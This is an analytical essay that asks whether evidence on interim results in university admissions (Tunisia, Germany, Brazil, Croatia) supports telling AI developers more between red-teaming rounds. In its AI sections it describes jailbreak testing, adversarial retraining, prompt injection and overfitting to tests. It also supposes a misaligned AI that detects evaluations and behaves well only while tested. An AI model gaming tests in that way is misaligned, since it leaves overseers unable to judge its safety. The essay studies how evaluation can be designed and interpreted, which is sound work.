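# Revealing evaluation results between rounds of AI testing: what developers learn and how tests get gamed

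## The argument for revealing results between rounds

Interim disclosure means telling participants their provisional results between the rounds of a process, while they can still change what they do. Some university admissions systems publish the score that would currently win a place on each programme during the application period, and applicants revise their choices in response. Something similar happens when outside testers report an artificial intelligence (AI) system's failures to its developer, who repairs the system before they test it again. Economists studying admissions have found that applicants who see interim results often choose better than those who do not. This suggests that testers should also tell AI developers more between rounds. Whether it is a good reason to do so depends on how similar the two settings are, and on some assumptions about tests that admissions systems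 do not need.

### A matching market, worked by hand

A matching market assigns people to places by preferences and priorities instead of prices. The economist Alvin Roth's examples include jobs, school places and marriages. Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962) begins with two practical problems. A college with a fixed number of seats does not know which admitted applicants will come, and an applicant who reveals that a college is her third choice may hurt her chances there.

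Their remedy was deferred acceptance, now the standard matching procedure. Each applicant applies to her favourite programme. Each programme puts the best applicants it has room for on a waiting list and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and each programme again keeps the best it has room for, choosing from both the newcomers and the people already on its list. When nobody has any applications left to make, everyone on a waiting list gets a place.

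Bó and Hakimov (2022), in *The iterative deferred acceptance mechanism*, give an example with three applicants and three one-seat programmes. With names and subjects added, it looks like this:

| Applicant | Order of preference | Economics score | Biology score | History score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | economics, history | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben | economics, biology | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Cara | biology, economics | 300 | 200 | 300 |

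An applicant's score can differ between programmes because they may weight the parts of a national exam differently. The higher score has priority.

In the first round, Ana and Ben apply to economics and Cara applies to biology. Economics provisionally accepts Ana, whose 200 beats Ben's 100, and rejects Ben. In the second round, Ben applies to biology, where his 300 beats Cara's 200, so Cara loses her provisional seat. In the third round, Cara applies to economics and displaces Ana, 300 to 200. In the fourth round, Ana applies to history, which has had no other applicants, and the process stops. Ana has history, Ben has biology and Cara has economics.

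Nobody got their first choice, but nobody can fairly complain, because those places went to applicants with higher scores. Ana and Ben would both rather study economics, but Cara outscored them there. Cara would rather study biology, but Ben outscored her. Economists call a matching stable if no applicant prefers a place that is empty or went to someone with lower priority. Gale and Shapley proved that deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching. An applicant who prefers another programme to her own must already have applied there and been rejected in favour of applicants with higher priority. Since a programme only replaces an applicant it holds with a better one, whoever ends up with the place outranks her. Gale and Shapley also proved that no other stable matching would give any applicant a place she likes more.

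A programme's cutoff is the lowest score that currently secures a place on it. In economics the cutoff was 200 for two rounds and then rose to 300. In biology it rose from 200 to 300 in the second round. History had no cutoff until the fourth round, when Ana's score of 100 set it. If all three applicants had seen the final cutoffs of 300, 300 and 100 at the start, each could have applied straight to the right programme, and the process would have taken one round instead of four.

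In the textbook version, applicants never need this information. They submit a complete ranking once, a computer runs all the rounds out of sight, and no applicant can gain by ranking programmes in anything but her true order. In almost all real systems, however, students may list only a few options, as Luflade (2017) points out in *The value of information in centralized school choice systems*, which uses Tunisian data. They therefore have to weigh their chances before they choose, because an applicant who fills a short list with programmes beyond her reach may end up without a place.

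Applicants used to guess their chances from earlier years' cutoffs. The newer systems that Bó and Hakimov describe let them judge their chances during the application process. The 2010 version of Brazil's system lasted four days. Applicants named one programme a day, the system published every programme's cutoff at the end of each of the first three days, and only the choice in place on the fourth day counted. According to *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* (2022), advances in information technology have led school and college systems to adopt procedures like this, in which students revise their applications in response to feedback.

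### One round of AI testing

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. A round is one cycle of testing, disclosure of results and response. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes several such rounds with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Starting in May 2025, the institute's testers looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5 from helping with biological misuse. They probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers probed again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

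A repair is any change the developer makes in response. After some of these reports, OpenAI re-engineered part of the product. After others, it corrected how it enforced its usage policies or further trained its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. Repairs also differ in depth. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers evaluated successive versions of its classifiers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found individually. But when the testers produced a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting many kinds of forbidden answer, Anthropic rebuilt the safeguard's architecture to address the whole class of weakness behind it.

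Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automate the cycle and write it down formally. Call the current model M<sub>t</sub>. Several red-teaming methods attack it, and the procedure keeps only the attacks that drew an unsafe response. It then trains a number of candidate models on those attacks, each by a different recipe, and scores each candidate by

gain = ASR(M<sub>t</sub>) − ASR(candidate),

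where ASR is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail, on a set of requests kept out of the training. A candidate can lower this rate by refusing everything, so the procedure also checks that it still follows instructions and does not turn away too many harmless requests. Of the candidates that pass, the one with the largest gain becomes M<sub>t+1</sub>, and the next round attacks that. If none passes, the loop stops.

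The scores decide which candidate goes forward, so the requests used for scoring are not strictly a held-out test, which is one whose items and results played no part in building or choosing the system. Zheng and colleagues got held-out evidence by testing with X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method they had left out of the training loop. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%.

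Evaluators can learn between rounds as well. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a red-teaming system that records each result and uses the record to choose its next test. It first covers every category of risk, then spends more of its budget on the categories that have produced failures. It found more failures than replaying a fixed list of prompts did. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that the number of failures it finds does not estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because the search targets weak spots.

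### Who receives the results

Brazil's system shows every applicant the same published cutoff, but the results of AI tests can go to three quite different recipients. The phrase "telling the developer" doesn't distinguish between two of them.

One is the developer's staff, who in OpenAI's work with the UK institute read reports, discussed them with the testers and decided what to change. They could draw a general lesson from a single failure, but they could also miss it.

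The system being trained also receives results, but only in the sense that training on them alters its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email, web page or file in the hope that a model will obey them. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 directly on the attacks GPT‑Red generated. The released model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. In a loop like this, an attack can pass from discovery to training without any engineer reading it.

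The remaining recipient is the public, which includes customers, regulators, rival developers and would-be attackers. Developers have often controlled what the public learns. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company summarises outside assessments in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models, and assessors who want to publish their own accounts must first submit them for its review and written approval. The independent evaluator METR (2026) opened its report on GPT‑5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

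### The argument as six premises

Nobody seems to have published the argument from admissions to red-teaming. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, where they propose that evaluators use game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, to design AI tests and check the reasoning built on them. The premises below are a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe for the experience of admissions to justify telling AI developers more.

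1. People choosing under uncertainty do better when they learn interim results.
2. The information stays reliable while its recipients react to it.
3. Developers in a red-teaming cycle learn from results as applicants do.
4. The test stays informative after the evaluator reveals its results.
5. A pass after repair means as much as a pass at the first attempt.
6. The system itself does not adapt to being tested.

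If all six hold, evaluators who disclose more between rounds will get safer systems, and will be able to tell that they have.

The argument needs a separate premise about reliability because reactions to interim results can make those results out of date. After the first round, Ana held the seat in economics and her score was the cutoff, so she could reasonably have stopped worrying. Then Ben acted on his rejection, Cara acted on hers, and Ana lost her seat even though nobody had misinformed her.

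The third premise connects two very different settings. Cara compares her score with a cutoff and applies elsewhere, but her score doesn't change. An engineer who receives a vulnerability report has to work out what weakness caused the failure, whether it shows up in other forms, and how to remove it without spoiling the product. The engineer then changes the system being tested. If the results go to the system in training, "learning" means adjusting parameters, which may have little in common with what an applicant does on seeing a cutoff.

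The rest of the argument has no counterpart in admissions. Cara wanted a place on a programme and now has one, whereas a developer who wants a safe system and gets a pass has only some evidence that the system is safe. Kovařík and colleagues point out that every evaluation relies on the assumption that behaviour during the test is informative about the system's impact in deployment. Disclosure weakens that assumption, because a developer who knows the test items may improve the system on those items and nowhere else. This is overfitting to the test, and the fourth premise is, in effect, that there will be too little of it to matter.

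The fifth premise is that equal scores justify equal confidence about new attacks, even if one system was trained on attacks from the test. For example, suppose two systems each resist the same hundred attacks. One had never encountered any of them, while the other had failed on thirty before its developer trained it on those thirty and retested it.

A calculation by Kovařík and colleagues shows how much depends on the system's own response to testing. Suppose a company thinks its coding assistant is equally likely to be sound or misaligned, meaning that it has objectives its makers did not intend, and that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, at random. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing wrong. A misaligned assistant would pass all of them with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, so the odds that this one is misaligned fall from even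 to less than 1 in 20,000.

The calculation assumes the 1% is the same in testing as in use. Even simple software can behave differently when tested. In some diesel cars, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and switched the engine into a low-emission mode until the test was over. An AI system might also be able to detect tests, a capacity researchers call evaluation awareness, and might behave differently because of it. If a misaligned assistant detected every test and wrote secure code each time, it would be certain to pass all 1,000. The odds would still be even, and another 10,000 tests would not change them.

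## How interim information improved university admissions

The first premise is that people choosing under uncertainty do better when they learn interim results. An applicant might discover that she has misjudged her chances, find out which programmes are worth researching, or notice that her strategy is failing while she can still change it. Economists have looked for each of these effects in admissions records and laboratory experiments, and have mostly found them. They have also found that some applicants lose out when others are better informed, and that some benefits come from having extra rounds rather than from what applicants learn in them.

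Applicants learn much more in some places than in others. According to *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions*, university applicants in Inner Mongolia, China, have 11 hours during which they can see cutoffs and their own rank at their first choice. Families choosing schools in Wake County, United States, have two weeks but see only how many applicants have made a school their first choice.

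### Learning which programmes are full

Tunisia tells applicants which programmes still have seats. Luflade studied about 11,000 students who specialised in mathematics and finished high school there in 2010. They could choose from 616 university programmes and list up to ten. Every programme used the same priority order, based on national exam results. The authorities divided the students into a top 30%, a middle 40% and a bottom 30%, and gave the top group its places first. They then published the number of seats left on each programme before the middle group applied, and again before the bottom group applied. By that point 326 of the 616 programmes were full. Without the updates, students in the bottom group would have had little more than the previous year's cutoffs to work out which programmes were full.

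A smaller example, adapted from one of Luflade's, shows how much an applicant can lose by guessing wrong. Suppose law and geography have two seats each, and Dora ranks last of three applicants and may list only one programme. Each of the two applicants ahead of her has a 75% chance of preferring law. Dora prefers it too: a place in law is worth 10 to her, a place in geography 7, and no place 0. With four seats for three applicants, at least one programme will always have a seat left for Dora, but she gets it only if she listed that programme.

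Law will be full if both of the others choose it, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. If Dora has listed law, her whole list then consists of a full programme and she gets nothing. How well she does on average depends on what she knows when she applies:

| What Dora takes into account | What she lists | Chance of no place | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what she likes | Law | 56% | 4.4 |
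| The odds as well | Geography | 6% | 6.6 |
| One applicant's actual choice | Whichever programme that applicant did not choose | 0% | 7.8 |
| Both applicants' actual choices | Law if it has a seat, otherwise geography | 0% | 8.3 |

Once Dora knows that one applicant has taken a seat in law, she can be sure of a seat in geography, because at most one other person will want it. Learning the second applicant's choice helps her less than learning the first. Full information also helps her much more if she would otherwise have listed law without thinking about her chances. Many Tunisian students seem to have chosen in a similar way. Luflade estimated that 64% of disadvantaged students and 50% of better-off ones simply listed their favourites among the programmes not yet declared full.

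Comparing students with almost the same exam score on either side of a group boundary can show whether they used the updates, because only those just below it saw the new figures before applying. At the boundary between the middle and bottom groups, students who had just seen an update were less likely to list programmes that had filled up. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to get a place from their list than students just above the boundary, 91% of whom got one. At the boundary between the top and middle groups, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

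This shows that students reacted sensibly, but not how much better off they were. To measure that, Luflade needed to know what students wanted, which is hard when some of them list safe programmes instead of the ones they prefer. Students at the front of each group had little reason to play safe, since they knew which seats were open and had few people ahead of them. Luflade estimated preferences from their lists and simulated the whole process with different numbers of updates. The results are given as how much nearer to home a student's university would have to be to make up for a worse placement.

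With no updates, the average student lost the equivalent of 41 km compared with a system in which everyone knew exactly which seats were open. Tunisia's three phases recovered 28 km, or about 67% of the loss. Two phases would have recovered 17 km, four 31 km and five 34 km.

The median gain from three phases was only 7 km, much less than the average, because most students would have got a place from their list anyway. But without updates, 9.1% would have got no programme on their list, and the authorities would have sent them to leftover seats. With three phases, about four in five of these students got a programme from their list, which was worth 544 km to them on average. Disadvantaged students gained 43 km on average and better-off students 18 km, partly because disadvantaged students were more likely to be near the bottom of the priority order, where most of the wrong guesses occurred.

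About 11% of students did worse with three phases than with one. A lower-ranked applicant sometimes gets a seat because a higher-ranked one doesn't realise it is open to her, and loses that seat once the higher-ranked applicant is well informed.

Luflade also tried moving the group boundaries. When the top half of students applied first, then the next 37.5%, then the last 12.5%, three phases recovered 90% of the loss, more than five equal phases did. The top students rarely needed updates, so it was better to save the updates for students who did.

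When the Tunisian authorities declared a programme full, it stayed full, so applicants could safely rule it out. Croatia's hourly provisional results and Brazil's daily cutoffs, which applicants could manipulate, were less dependable.

A better choice of programme also does not always lead to a better outcome. *When Information is Not Enough* (Ajayi, Friedman and Lucas, 2020) describes an experiment in Ghana that gave randomly selected students general advice on how to apply and figures on how selective and successful each secondary school was, but no interim results. The students applied to different schools and won places at more effective ones, but they were no more likely to enrol on time, or at all. Personalised information on a centralised admissions platform was more successful. *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues,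 2025) found that it raised admission rates among students who had initially gone unmatched, and that the improvement in enrolment lasted.

### Deciding what to research

In Luflade's model, students know which programmes they prefer and are unsure only of which will admit them. Many real students don't know their preferences either. Finding out means reading brochures, visiting campuses and talking to current students, and nobody can do that for hundreds of programmes. An applicant who knows that a university will take her has good reason to spend her time researching that one.

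Germany's admissions system for oversubscribed programmes makes this visible. For 34 days in July and August, programmes send offers to their highest-ranked applicants. Programmes cannot withdraw an offer during this period, and a student may accept one, hold several or wait for more. A computer then runs a version of deferred acceptance for students who are still undecided, with the programmes proposing.

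*Decentralizing Centralized Matching Markets* (Grenet, He and Kübler, 2021), later published as *Preference Discovery in University Admissions* (2022), used 2015–16 records of 21,711 students who had each applied to at least two programmes that would have taken them, and who accepted one. On average, a student accepted a given programme from this set with probability 38.5%. That probability rose by 8.7 percentage points if the programme's offer arrived during the 34 days instead of in the computerised phase, and by 11.8 points if it was the first offer to arrive. The 11.8-point increase is about as much as if the university had been 79 km closer to home.

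Students who already knew their preferences should not have cared about the order of offers, because they could keep every offer while they waited for the others. The dates depended mostly on how quickly each university's admissions office processed its paperwork, and the very earliest offers came from slightly less desirable programmes, so programme quality is unlikely to explain why the order mattered. Before any offers went out, students had ranked the early programmes no higher than the others, but by the end of the 34 days they ranked them higher.

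Grenet and colleagues concluded that an early offer prompted students to research the university that had made it. Their survey supports this. Many students had not yet formed preferences when the process began, and they tended to spend more time learning about universities that had already made them an offer. Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, reproduced the main results, then reproduced them again in different software after rebuilding the data from scratch. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the replication doesn't show why students preferred early offers.

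The early-offer effect isn't necessarily good for students. If a mediocre university has an efficient admissions office, its early offer may lead students to spend time researching it that they would have better spent on other universities. In Grenet and colleagues' model, a student could end up worse off under the German system than under ordinary deferred acceptance, in which she hears nothing until the end. They therefore proposed that all early offers arrive on the same day. Students would still learn which universities were within reach, but no university would gain an advantage by making its offer first. In simulations with the German data, this change made 72.2% of students better off than under ordinary deferred acceptance and 20.8% worse off. Compared with the existing German system, it helped 41.7% and hurt 37.1%, so sending early offers on the same day brought a much smaller improvement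 than introducing them at all.

Admissions records don't show how much research a student did or how much effort it took. *Costly information acquisition in centralized matching markets* (Hakimov, Kübler and Pan, 2023) avoids this problem by using an experiment in which subjects paid to find out which universities they preferred. All the universities ranked applicants in the same order. In one version, subjects did their research and submitted a list without knowing which universities would admit them. In another, they also saw cutoffs from earlier cohorts. In the third, subjects chose one after another in order of priority, so each could see which universities still had seats before paying for any research.

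Subjects did best when they chose one after another. They got better places, spent less on research and made fewer mistakes about what to research. Those who saw past cutoffs did less well, but still better than those who saw nothing. The two groups got places of about the same quality, but those who saw cutoffs wasted less money investigating universities that would have rejected them.

The advantage of choosing one after another largely held when Hakimov and colleagues changed the type of research and its price, but the advantage of seeing past cutoffs did not. Subjects who saw cutoffs still spent less, but they also got somewhat worse places and were not significantly better off overall. Past cutoffs are an imperfect guide because this year's applicants may want different things. Hakimov and colleagues cite data from Ghana in which the correlation between schools' cutoffs in 2007 and 2008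 was 0.84 overall but only 0.37 among the less selective schools.

*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason not to tell every applicant her exact chances, even though knowing what is within reach is useful. In the paper's experiment, three students chose between two schools. School A had one seat and paid 30 Australian dollars to the student who got it. School B had room for everyone and paid each student either 40 or 10 dollars, with equal probability. Each student could pay to find out which amount she would get at School B.

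Let p be her chance of getting into A if she tries. If she does no research, B is worth 25 dollars to her on average, so she tries for A and falls back on B if she fails. She can expect

30p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 5p.

If she does the research, half the time she learns that B would pay 40 dollars and goes there. The other half she learns that it would pay only 10, tries for A and can expect 30p + 10(1 − p). Her overall average is

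½ × 40 + ½ × (10 + 20p) = 25 + 10p.

The research is therefore worth 5p dollars to her, before subtracting its cost. A student certain of a seat at A gains 5 dollars from it, while a student with no chance of one gains nothing, because she will end up at B whatever she learns.

But her research can also help others, because if she finds out that B suits her better, she leaves the seat at A for someone else. Students who know their priority is low have no reason to do research, so exact information about priorities can reduce this benefit for everyone. Artemov and Pan showed that, in theory, students would do better overall if some of them knew only roughly where they stood, since more of them would then think research worthwhile. Escobar and Montes (2025), in *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets*, reached a related conclusion about the number of seats. In their model of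 a large market, full transparency about that number is not the best policy.

In the laboratory, however, Artemov and Pan's subjects did best with full information about their priority, less well with partial information and worst with none. The theory assumes that people given a rough idea of their priority will correctly work out their chances, but many subjects couldn't, and full information saved them from having to. Even subjects who were given their exact chances did not always respond to them correctly, so people may not make good use of whatever they learn.

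### Noticing that a strategy is failing

Many applicants misreport their preferences, both in experiments and in real admissions, even when they can list every programme and have nothing to gain from misreporting. Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, tested whether applicants would do better if they were told how their applications were going.

Each market in the experiment had eight students and eight universities, and subjects did not know for certain where they stood in the universities' priority orders. The experiment compared three versions of the procedure, with 96 subjects in each. Every subject played 20 rounds, each with new preferences and priorities, which gave 240 markets per version. The measure of success was how often a market ended in a stable matching.

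| How subjects applied | What they learned during the process | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One complete ranking | Nothing | 37.1% |
| One university at a time | Whether it had kept or rejected them | 60.4% |
| One university at a time | The same, plus every university's current cutoff | 65.4% |

Subjects were more honest in the step-by-step versions, which is the opposite of what incentive theory would suggest. Applying to one university at a time weakens the incentive to be honest, because honesty is then only guaranteed to be best if the others are honest too.

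Bó and Hakimov explain this by the most common mistake, which they call the skipping strategy. A subject doesn't apply to her favourite university because she expects a rejection, and picks one she thinks will accept her. If she has submitted a complete ranking, she hears nothing until the market is over. If she is applying step by step and that university rejects her, she learns at once that she is a poor judge of her own chances. After a few such rejections, she may stop trying to predict who will accept her and apply to her favourite instead.

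Showing cutoffs added less, though it still had a statistically significant effect on behaviour. The effect came from subjects who had already been rejected. When they saw the cutoffs, almost all of them then applied to their favourite among the universities still open to them.

Rejections taught subjects much more about strategies that had failed outright than about strategies that had worked but could have worked better. If a subject skipped her favourite university and her safe choice kept her, nothing seemed to have gone wrong, even if her favourite would have taken her too. In the version with cutoffs she might see her mistake, but the rules did not let anyone leave a university that was holding her application.

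Klijn and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, but their step-by-step procedure did not produce significantly more stable outcomes than a single complete ranking. The procedure was equivalent to the version in which Bó and Hakimov's subjects learned only whether a university had kept or rejected them. Bó and Hakimov suggest two reasons for the difference. First, Klijn and colleagues used markets of only four students and four schools. People make fewer mistakes when they have fewer options to rank, so there were fewer to correct, and the shorter process also gave subjects less feedback. Second, Klijn and colleagues' subjects knew everyone's preferences and priorities from the start, so they would have learned little from a rejection that they couldn't have worked out themselves.

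Both reasons are plausible, but the two experiments differ in size and in what subjects knew, so comparing them can't show which reason mattered. If the explanation is right, it reasonably narrows the first premise to the claim that interim results help people who face a complicated choice and don't already know what the results will be.

Evidence from auctions gives some support to the feedback explanation. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, but people often bid more. They overbid less in an open auction with a rising price. Bó and Hakimov suggest that this is because bidders see others still bidding when the price passes what they themselves were willing to pay, and realise that going higher would only win them the item for more than it is worth to them. They cite a later experiment by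 Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in which people made more mistakes when they could not see others dropping out.

### Separating information from extra chances

A multi-round process usually gives people more chances as well as more information, and an extra chance can help even someone who learned nothing from earlier rounds. The same applies to AI testing, where another round gives a developer more time to fix problems as well as a report on what went wrong.

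The French admissions system of 2015 shows how much extra rounds alone can help. Students submitted a ranked list, and the system made offers in three rounds. Some students declined their offers because they had found a place outside the system, and their seats went to others in the next round. A student with an offer could accept it, reject it, or hold it while she waited for a better one. Waiting carried no risk because she kept her offer unless a better one replaced it.

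In *Sequential College Admission Mechanisms and Off-Platform Options* (2025), De Groote, Fabre and colleagues found that only 55% of students who missed out on their first choice in the first round waited for a better offer. Of those who waited, 29% eventually received one. Students had reason to settle early, because they can't easily find cheap housing or arrange a part-time job until they have a final answer. De Groote and colleagues estimated that for the median student, waiting was as unpleasant as studying 172 km further from home, while the average difference between a student's first and second choices was worth only 103 km.

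In their simulations, the three-round system was still much better than a single round. The option to wait was worth an average of 353 km per student. Among students who would have missed their first choice in a one-round system, the share leaving higher education without a degree fell by 5.4%. These gains came largely from reassigning seats that other students had rejected. Disadvantaged students found waiting harder and were less likely to do it, whereas in Tunisia disadvantaged students gained most from the updates.

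The French findings also suggest that students in Germany may have accepted early offers because they wanted the process to be over, not because they had learned more about the universities. Grenet and colleagues considered some versions of this explanation, including a wish to start looking for housing early, and found them unlikely to account for the effect. Their survey also provides direct evidence that early offers changed what students researched. But either a dislike of waiting or new information could lead a student to take the first offer she gets, and De Groote and colleagues found that the dislike of waiting was strong in France.

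Luflade faced a similar problem, because Tunisian students who failed to get into any programme on their list could apply again with the next group. This second chance might have helped them by letting them aim higher the first time. Luflade argues that it can't have mattered much, because students in the top group had it and gained very little from the three-phase system. This is reassuring, but top students were rarely in danger of getting nothing, so a second chance would not have helped them much. It might have helped the middle group more.

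The laboratory experiments separate the two effects more cleanly. When Hakimov and colleagues had subjects choose one after another, nobody got an extra turn, but subjects knew what was available before they paid for research. They did better in every environment tested in the original experiment. Bó and Hakimov's cutoffs also added only information to an otherwise unchanged procedure, and they raised the share of stable outcomes by just 5 points. The 23-point improvement from applying step by step is harder to interpret, because subjects not only heard each result but also made a series of small decisions instead of one large one. Bó and Hakimov considered several other explanations before settling on feedback.

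The kind of information seems to matter more than the amount. Subjects benefited most from definite information about their own position, such as which universities would admit them. General statistics, such as admission cutoffs, helped less and did so less reliably. In AI testing, a report that a particular attack got past a system's safeguards is closer to definite information about one's own position, while an overall attack success rate is closer to a general statistic.

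## When interim information misleads applicants or is manipulated

The second premise is that interim results stay reliable as people react to them. Tunisia's did, because programmes stayed full once they had filled. In systems that publish provisional results, however, cutoffs have fallen after applicants relied on them, groups of applicants have manipulated them, and many people have read too much into them or run out of time to respond.

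### Cutoffs that fall on the last day

In deferred acceptance, a full programme lets an applicant go only when a better one arrives, so its cutoff can rise but never fall. In Brazil's system, applicants could move to any programme on any day, and only the fourth day's choices counted. A programme's cutoff could therefore fall when a strong applicant left.

The 2016 version of Bó and Hakimov's paper gives a simple example. A programme has one seat, and on the third day its only applicant has a score of 200, so the system publishes a cutoff of 200. Someone with a score of, say, 150 wants the seat, but she sees the cutoff and applies elsewhere. On the fourth day the first applicant switches to another programme and nobody replaces her. The seat stays empty, although the applicant with 150 could have had it.

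In January 2016, more than 2.5 million Brazilians competed for about 228,000 seats, divided among 25,686 options. On average, nearly 9% of cutoffs fell from one day to the next, and the share grew as the deadline approached. More than 10% of final cutoffs were lower than the last ones applicants saw before making their final choice. Of the cutoffs that fell on the last day, 19% dropped by more than 20 percentile points in the national ranking of cutoffs.

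These records don't include applicants' preferences, so they can't show how many people gave up a place they wanted. They do show that for almost nine in ten options, an applicant whose score was below the last published cutoff was right not to choose that option, but she couldn't have known which options were the exceptions.

### Raising a cutoff on purpose

An applicant who can lower a programme's cutoff by leaving can also raise it by applying. Bó and Hakimov show how a group can use this to get a weak applicant into a popular programme. In their example, with names added, three programmes have one seat each and use the same exam score.

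| Applicant | Score | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Emil | 100 | medicine, physics, chemistry |
| Fay | 200 | medicine, physics, chemistry |
| Goran | 300 | medicine, physics, chemistry |
| Hana | 400 | physics, medicine, chemistry |

Suppose everyone chooses the programme they like best among those whose cutoffs they can meet. Goran then gets medicine, Hana gets physics and Fay gets chemistry. Emil has the lowest score and gets no place.

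Now suppose Hana and Emil work together. For three days Hana applies to medicine, which is not her first choice, while Emil applies to chemistry.

| Day | Medicine cutoff | Physics cutoff | Chemistry cutoff | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 100 | Hana holds medicine, ahead of Goran and Fay |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 100 | Goran and Fay both try physics, and Goran holds it |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | 200 | Fay moves to chemistry and displaces Emil |
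| 4 | 100 | 400 | 200 | Hana switches to physics and displaces Goran; Emil takes medicine |

Emil gets into medicine with the lowest score of the four. Goran's 300 would easily have won him that seat, but he finds out too late to apply. He responded sensibly to every published cutoff but ends up with no place. Hana loses nothing by helping Emil, because she gets physics either way.

In a programme with hundreds of seats, a group would need hundreds of strong applicants to move the cutoff much. But Brazil's federal universities divide their seats by programme and then by applicants' income and ethnicity, and in January 2016 the median option had five seats.

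There is some evidence that people do this. Bó and Hakimov quote a 2014 China News report about Inner Mongolia, where officials noticed the ranking of applicants changing two or three minutes before the deadline. The officials concluded that high schools were organising strong students to occupy seats for weaker ones. For Brazil, Bó and Hakimov found only a YouTube video explaining the method, so we know that people knew about it but not how often they used it.

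A single applicant can also gain by applying late. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Cara, Ana applied to economics in the first round and set off a chain of rejections through which she eventually lost the seat. Under Brazil's four-day rules she could have kept it by waiting. For the first two days, Ben holds economics and Cara holds biology. On the third day Ana applies to economics and displaces Ben. On the fourth day Ben moves to biology and displaces Cara. Cara's score of 300 would beat Ana's 200 in economics, but there is no fifth day to apply, so Cara is left without a seat while Ana keeps her first choice.

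If Cara expects this, she may protect herself by applying to economics early, even though she prefers biology. So one applicant's delay can give others a reason to stop choosing honestly. Delay doesn't work in the same way in Inner Mongolia, because all universities there rank applicants by the same score. Anyone Ana displaced would have a lower score than hers, and so would anyone displaced after that, so none of them could displace her.

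Bó and Hakimov's revised procedure, the step-by-step version with cutoffs from their experiment, removes both problems by making provisional choices binding. At each step, only applicants without a provisional place choose again, and they choose from the programmes that would currently accept them. This continues until no one is rejected. Cutoffs therefore never fall, so an applicant can safely rule out any programme whose cutoff is above her score.

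Hana would now lose her place in physics if she tried to help Emil by applying to medicine. She would have to stay in medicine, because nobody has a high enough score to displace her, and Emil still wouldn't get in. Ana couldn't gain by waiting either, because the process would continue until Cara had applied to economics. Bó and Hakimov proved that if everyone else always picks their favourite among the programmes open to them, no single applicant can gain at another's expense, and no group can do so by manipulating cutoffs. Some auctions have similar rules to stop bidders from hiding their intentions until the last moment.

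The binding rule also stops applicants from correcting an overcautious choice, and the process may take many rounds. As one remedy, Bó and Hakimov suggest running a fixed number of rounds, then asking applicants to rank their remaining options and having a computer complete the process.

### Overreacting to a provisional rejection

Applicants can misread provisional results even when nobody is manipulating those results. In Croatia, more than 30,000 applicants a year can each list up to ten of over 700 programmes. For five to eleven days, the system runs deferred acceptance every hour on everyone's current lists. It shows each applicant which programme would admit her and her rank at each programme on her list. Only the lists in place at the deadline count.

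Kovač, Neilson and Raith (2025), in *College Application Choices in a Repeated Deferred Acceptance (DA) Setting*, studied the hourly records for 2012 to 2015. The average programme's cutoff changed in about 30% of hours. In all four years, more cutoffs fell than rose between the first results and the deadline (222 fell and 66 rose in 2012). An early rejection therefore tended to make an applicant's chances look worse than they were.

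Kovač and colleagues studied how applicants responded to rejection itself using a regression-discontinuity design, which Luflade also used at Tunisia's group boundaries. The design compares applicants just above a cutoff, who see a provisional admission, with applicants just below it, who have almost the same prospects but see a provisional rejection.

The main comparison was of how often applicants changed their first-choice programme during the last ten hours. In 2015, about 3.5% of applicants just below the cutoff did so in any given hour, 0.6 percentage points more than among those just above it. Across the years and the different definitions of "just below", a provisional rejection made a change 11 to 23% more likely. The true effect is probably larger, because the records don't show who had logged in and seen the results. However, Kovač and colleagues also found some significant effects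 when they repeated the analysis with false cutoffs close to the real ones. Applicants may therefore have been responding partly to how close they were to the cutoff, and not only to which side they were on.

Whether this was an overreaction depends on the applicants' actual chances. Kovač and colleagues estimated these by simulating the final admissions 500 times with randomly drawn lists. In 2015, applicants in the group just below the cutoff still had a 95% chance of admission on average, compared with 98% for those just above. In 2012 the figures were 51% and 82%, so a rejection was much more informative that year.

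But even a 51% chance is no reason to remove a favourite programme. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant whose first choice rejects her is considered for her second choice just as if she had listed it first. Most applicants also had room to add safer programmes, since the average list had only about four. A rejection may have led some applicants to research other programmes and find one they preferred, which would be a better reason to change their lists.

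The updates helped the applicants who most needed them. In 2015, about 8% of applicants began with lists that gave them at least a 90% chance of getting no place. By the deadline, their average risk had fallen by about 20 percentage points, mainly because they replaced programmes that were out of reach with ones that were easier to get into, not because they made their lists longer. In the other years, the fall was between 6 and 20 percentage points.

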